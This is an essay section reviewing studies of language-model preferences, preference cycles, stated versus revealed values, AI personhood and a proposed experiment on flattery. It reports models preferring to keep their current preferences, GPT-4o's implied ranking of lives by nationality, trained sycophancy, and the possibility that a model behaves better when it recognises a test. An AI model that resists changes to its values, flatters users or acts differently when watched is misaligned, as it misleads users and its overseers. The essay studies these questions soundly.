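Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model could answer only "A" or "B". They tested 23 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options, because a model with no preference often picks the same letter regardless of which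 outcome it labels.

They then fitted a utility model to the answers. It treats the utility of an outcome as a number that varies a little from one occasion to the next, with a mean μ and a variance σ²:

probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If two outcomes have means of 1.5 and 0.5 and variances of 0.5 each, the value is 1, and the model should choose the first outcome 84% of the time. If the means are equal, it should choose each outcome half the time.

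The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, the probability that preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its prizes, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory requires. When Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

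Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it may deny this if someone asks directly.

A person who noticed this pattern in her own choices might call it a prejudice and try to resist it. The experiment couldn't detect whether a model would judge its own preferences this way, because the model could answer only "A" or "B". It measures the strength of a model's preferences, meaning how reliably the model picks one outcome over another and how much of one it would trade for the other. Two models could have the same fitted utilities even if one would condemn its ranking of nationalities and the other would defend it.

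Mazeika and colleagues also tested something closer to a judgement about goals. They measured the utility a model assigned to futures in which its preference between two outcomes had flipped. Larger models gave lower utility to futures in which strong preferences had flipped. These are preferences about preferences, like those of Jeffrey's smoker, but the models mostly preferred to keep the preferences they had, as the stamp counter does, while the smoker wants to lose one of his. A model that favoured the reversal of one of its strong preferences would be more interesting, and the overall trend could hide a few such cases. Mazeika and colleagues add that the result doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

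### Cycles in a next-word predictor

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that preferences this tidy can't fully explain a language model's choices. When asked to choose between two actions, a language model either outputs the words most likely to follow the question or draws its answer at random according to the words' probabilities, and neither procedure calculates which action is better.

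Suppose a model can write an essay, a poem or a translation, and its answers reflect the following probabilities for how the three might rank:

| Ranking, best first | Probability |
|---|---|
| Essay, poem, translation | 0.4 |
| Poem, translation, essay | 0.2 |
| Translation, essay, poem | 0.2 |
| Translation, poem, essay | 0.2 |

The model picks the essay over the poem because the rankings that favour the essay have a total probability of 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. It likewise picks the poem over the translation and the translation over the essay, each with a total probability of 0.6. Each ranking in the table is consistent, but the model's choices form a cycle, so someone could charge it a small fee for every swap.

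The argument assumes that the model's probabilities are consistent across differently worded questions and that the model spreads its probability over enough rankings. If one ranking has more than half the probability, a model that always gives the most likely answer will follow that ranking, so its answers will never form a cycle. A model that samples its answers can still produce a cycle. If it gives 60% of its probability to one ranking and 40% to the reverse, its answers to three separate questions form a cycle 24% of the time. With 99% and 1%, they do so about 1% of the time.

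The two results are therefore compatible. Three outcomes picked at random from a list of 500 will usually differ greatly, as a kayak and an asteroid strike do, and a large model will be almost certain how to rank them. Goldstein shows that cycles should remain where the model is less certain, but leaves open how common they are. He also accepts that they can disappear within a single conversation, because the model can read its earlier answers and choose in line with them. Thornley's rule protected the witness from the money pump similarly, by letting her past choices restrict her later ones.

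Goldstein concludes that language models trained with rewards may not have beliefs and desires, because their word probabilities explain their behaviour better than any set of goals. This goes further than his argument supports. The activity of the witness's brain cells also explains her behaviour in more detail than her desires do, but we still say she wants to keep her job.

Coherent preferences are poor evidence that an agent has judged the worth of its goals. The stamp counter is coherent but has never judged its goal, while Maurice's preferences were circular because he judged that staying at home would be cowardly.

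### Do preferred outcomes make a model work harder?

People usually put more effort into things they care about. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models do the same. Zhou and Ackerman first repeated the forced choices with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, using outcomes about religions, animal species, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, so the newer models' choices were at least as orderly as those of the older models.

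Zhou and Ackerman then gave the models four kinds of writing task: essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each prompt had two versions, one with an outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking and one with an outcome from the bottom third. A panel of three other language models made 8,400 comparisons between the paired texts without seeing the promised outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the prompt to check that the quality of the writing could change at all.

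| First prompt compared with second | How often the panel preferred the first text |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome, low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for maximum effort, no plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer, "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause, no cause mentioned | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the study, adds that larger gaps in utility made no difference, and that even a prize of saving 1,000 human lives didn't produce better writing than no prize. A reader objected that the models could probably tell that the competition was fake. The reply was that harmful causes, such as research into weapons aimed at ethnic groups, did lower the quality when they appeared in the same kind of prompt. That is a good reply, although a model may react to an alarming phrase without believing that the competition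 is real.

Another reader asked how people would do in the same test, which nobody had measured. This matters because a conscientious translator works as carefully for a client she dislikes as for one she admires. Models trained to do good work for everybody might do the same, so their steady effort doesn't prove that they lack motives. Zhou and Ackerman are right, though, that a coherent ranking isn't proof of motives either.

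Other studies have found preferences that affect behaviour. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated how motivated they were to do various tasks, and in separate sessions chose one of two tasks and carried it out. They tended to choose the task they had rated higher. When a model chose the same task twice, that task's rating was on average 12 points above the other's. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* replies that a model's liking for a task may just be a forecast of how well it will do it. That wouldn't explain a result in *Value Leakage* (2026), where models did a multi-step task to earn a donation, and how long they persisted depended on who would receive it. So the seven models' indifference to the prize in a writing competition doesn't extend to every model and task.

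The models wrote worse essays for harmful causes, as they would if they judged causes against a standard. But Zhou and Ackerman chose those causes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them. The quality of the essays therefore can't show whether the models judged the causes wicked or wrote worse because the prompt resembled requests they had been trained to refuse.

### What models say and what they choose

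People's judgements of worth often show up as a gap between what they say and what they do. The witness, for example, says that testifying would be worthier but keeps quiet. Several studies have looked for similar gaps in language models.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers in standard economic questionnaires with their choices in strategic games. The models put more weight on their partner's winnings and on the environment in the questionnaires than in the games. Researchers have found that such questionnaires predict people's behaviour in games. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites work by Gu and colleagues that also found a large difference between stated and revealed preferences. It also cites work by Rozen and colleagues, who found that the consistency of a model's values depended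 strongly on how they asked about them.

The size of the gap also depends on which answers the questions allow. Most studies force a model to pick one of two values or actions. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let models answer that they had no preference or that it depended. When models could give these answers to questions about abstract values, their remaining answers matched their forced choices in concrete scenarios much better, because weak preferences were excluded. When they could give these answers in the scenarios instead, many models did so nearly every time, and the match fell to about zero or below.

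These studies rely mainly on what models say they would do. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) used a stricter test, making 20 models from ten providers perform the tasks they chose. The models had similar preferences over questions and occupational tasks. They may agree because they share good reasons, but similar training data would produce the same agreement.

We can't tell from any of these gaps whether a model has judged a goal. A model that praises generosity and then keeps the money in a game may, like the witness, hold a standard and fail to live up to it, or it may only have learned to say generous things. A model with no gap might merely have learned to describe whatever it does.

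### Reflection and commitment

Some philosophers have proposed conditions that a system must meet before we could credit it with a standard of its own. In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) gives three conditions for being a person. The system must be an agent that adapts its behaviour to pursue coherent goals. It must have a theory of mind, meaning that it understands that others have beliefs and aims, and it must be able to use this understanding to communicate. It must also be self-aware, which includes self-reflection, the ability to evaluate itself and change itself as a result. Ward connects self-reflection with Frankfurt's second-order volitions.

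Ward found mixed evidence for most of this. For example, Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky decisions and found that the models could then describe themselves as risk-takers, although the training text never mentioned it. That is self-knowledge, but a gambler can know that he gambles without considering whether he should. Ward knew of no evaluation that tested whether any AI system reflects on its goals.

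His condition combines judging a goal with changing it, but either can happen without the other. The witness judges her wish for comfort and keeps it. The stamp counter changed its goal when a collector paid it to, without judging the worth of stamps. A test for self-reflection would have to establish why a system changed, which a change in behaviour alone can't show.

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, offers a criterion for commitment to a norm that researchers can apply without access to a system's thoughts. A system has a "meta-reflective capacity" towards a goal if it keeps doing as well as its limits allow when those limits change, switching to another method if necessary. He argues that a system is committed to a norm if and only if it has this capacity, and that the commitment is stronger when fewer conditions make the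 capacity fail. For example, a vegan who eats meat only when she is starving is more committed than one who also eats it when refusing would be rude, because the second gives in whenever the first would and in other cases too.

Fleig-Goldstein argues that, by this test, language models already have limited commitments, even though training by reward produced them. GPT-3 would agree that 3 + 3 is 7 if a user insisted, while GPT-4 stuck to 6. Sarma, who holds that such training can't produce real norms, would call this another learned response. Fleig-Goldstein replies that a commitment can begin as a learned response, as long as it survives when it becomes harder to keep. As a case of failure, he describes some image generators that were asked for a picture of a room with no elephant. They drew an elephant, apologised when the user pointed it out, and drew another. This is good evidence that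 they had learned how people talk about mistakes but not how to correct them.

The criterion is useful for identifying what governs a system's behaviour, but it doesn't separate worthy goals from strong ones. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a system can be committed to any end, such as winning at chess. Our addict will find a new dealer when the police arrest the old one, borrow when he runs out of money, and walk when the buses stop. He meets the condition as well as the vegans do, yet he despises the drug. Fleig-Goldstein could answer that the addict's commitment is limited, because a pill that removed the craving would end his efforts. But on his account a limited commitment is still a commitment, and it seems wrong to say that the addict is committed to heroin in the way the vegan is committed to sparing animals.

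### A standard that somebody else wrote

Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, doubts that a model would be using its own standard even if it judged its conduct and acted on the result. She draws on Taylor, who held that people and animals have "original purpose", while a machine has only the purposes that its designers and users give it. His example is a computer working out a payroll. If somebody else runs the same program tomorrow to calculate pi, then the computer is calculating pi.

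Dai applies this to constitutional training. She allows that rating answers by written principles might be a form of strong evaluation, since the training is in effect a way to judge which version of the model would be morally better. But people wrote the principles, so she concludes that the model would be evaluating itself by a purpose derived from theirs.

The obvious reply is that people also get their standards from others, so if a standard that comes from outside can't be one's own, nobody has standards of their own. The witness learned the word "cowardly" from her parents and teachers, and if they had raised her among people who prized obedience above everything, she might think her silence admirable. Dai herself grants that a person's moral judgements depend partly on social and cultural context.

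Taylor's computer is also a poor comparison for a trained model. What the payroll program is doing depends on who is using it. But a model that refuses to help with a weapon does so against the user's wishes, and it might go on refusing after its developer went out of business. The developer caused this tendency, as the witness's parents caused hers, but it no longer depends on what anyone is using the model for.

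Dai's argument works better if it concerns what an agent can do with a standard after learning it. The witness can use some of the standards she learned to criticise others, as she did when she gave up her old idea of loyalty. Mazeika and colleagues, by contrast, changed the preferences of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, by training it on about 10,000 questions answered by a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The training gave the model no arguments and no chance to object. A person whose opinions changed like that would have reason to wonder whether they were hers. But people acquire many opinions without argument, and some of these are their own because they can later defend them or give them up for a reason. Experiments would have to show whether a model can do this with the principles it was trained on.

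### An experiment with flattery

Training with human ratings tends to make models flatter people. Researchers could use this tendency to test whether a model that condemns one of its own habits also acts on that judgment.

The researchers would first ask the model, in a few hundred separate conversations, what it thinks of flattering users, and record its reasons. Suppose it usually says that flattery is wrong because people lose money on bad plans that others praised. The model then reviews weak business plans in new conversations that mention none of this. Some users ask for a plain opinion, while others beg for praise with increasing urgency. Judges who can't see the user's message decide whether each review hides the plan's faults. Pleading is a better temptation than a donation, since Zhou and Ackerman's models didn't write better for outcomes they preferred. Before running the test,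 though, the researchers should confirm that pleading increases flattery in models that haven't condemned it.

The next step is to test the model on one case where its stated reason doesn't apply and another where it does. In the first, a user closed his business years ago and wants to remember his plan fondly, so no money is at risk. In the second, a user asks the model only to correct the spelling in a letter inviting his mother to put her savings into a hopeless scheme. He hasn't asked for praise, but the letter could lead to the harm the model described. If the model acts on its stated reason, it should be gentler with the first user and warn the second.

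To check that the test works, the researchers would also run it on two altered copies of the model. They would train one copy to write essays against flattery, without training it on reviews, and reward the other for blunt reviews without ever discussing why.

| | Condemns flattery when asked | Stays honest when the user begs | Adjusts when its reason stops or starts to apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy trained to write essays | Yes | No | No |
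| Copy trained to be blunt | Perhaps | Yes | No |
| Model governed by its stated standard | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the copies don't behave as the table predicts, for instance because the essays also change the reviews, the researchers need better copies before they can draw conclusions about the original.

So far the model has judged single answers. Engineers could test whether it applies the standard to its objective by showing it two reward rules for training its successor, one that rewards pleasing the user and one that rewards telling him what he needs to know. They would have to commit to using the rule it picks. They should also give the honest rule a drawback, such as less training on tasks the model likes, because the essay-writing copy could pick that rule just to condemn flattery again. And they could tell the model that its developer has dropped honesty from its written principles.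 If it then switches to the other rule and can give no reason except that the principles have changed, Dai's description fits it well.

A model that recognised the test might behave better than usual, so the researchers would have to hide the test among ordinary requests. A model that passed might still be like Clara, who made the same choice as Ruth for different reasons. Varying the reasons makes this less likely.

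A model that failed might still have judged flattery to be unworthy, since the witness also gives in to a motive she condemns. The researchers could therefore offer it, before the reviews begin, a second program that removes unearned praise from whatever it writes. The addict who hates his craving would take a pill that ended it. If the model condemns flattery but turns down the program and goes on flattering, we have little reason to think it actually judged flattery to be unworthy.
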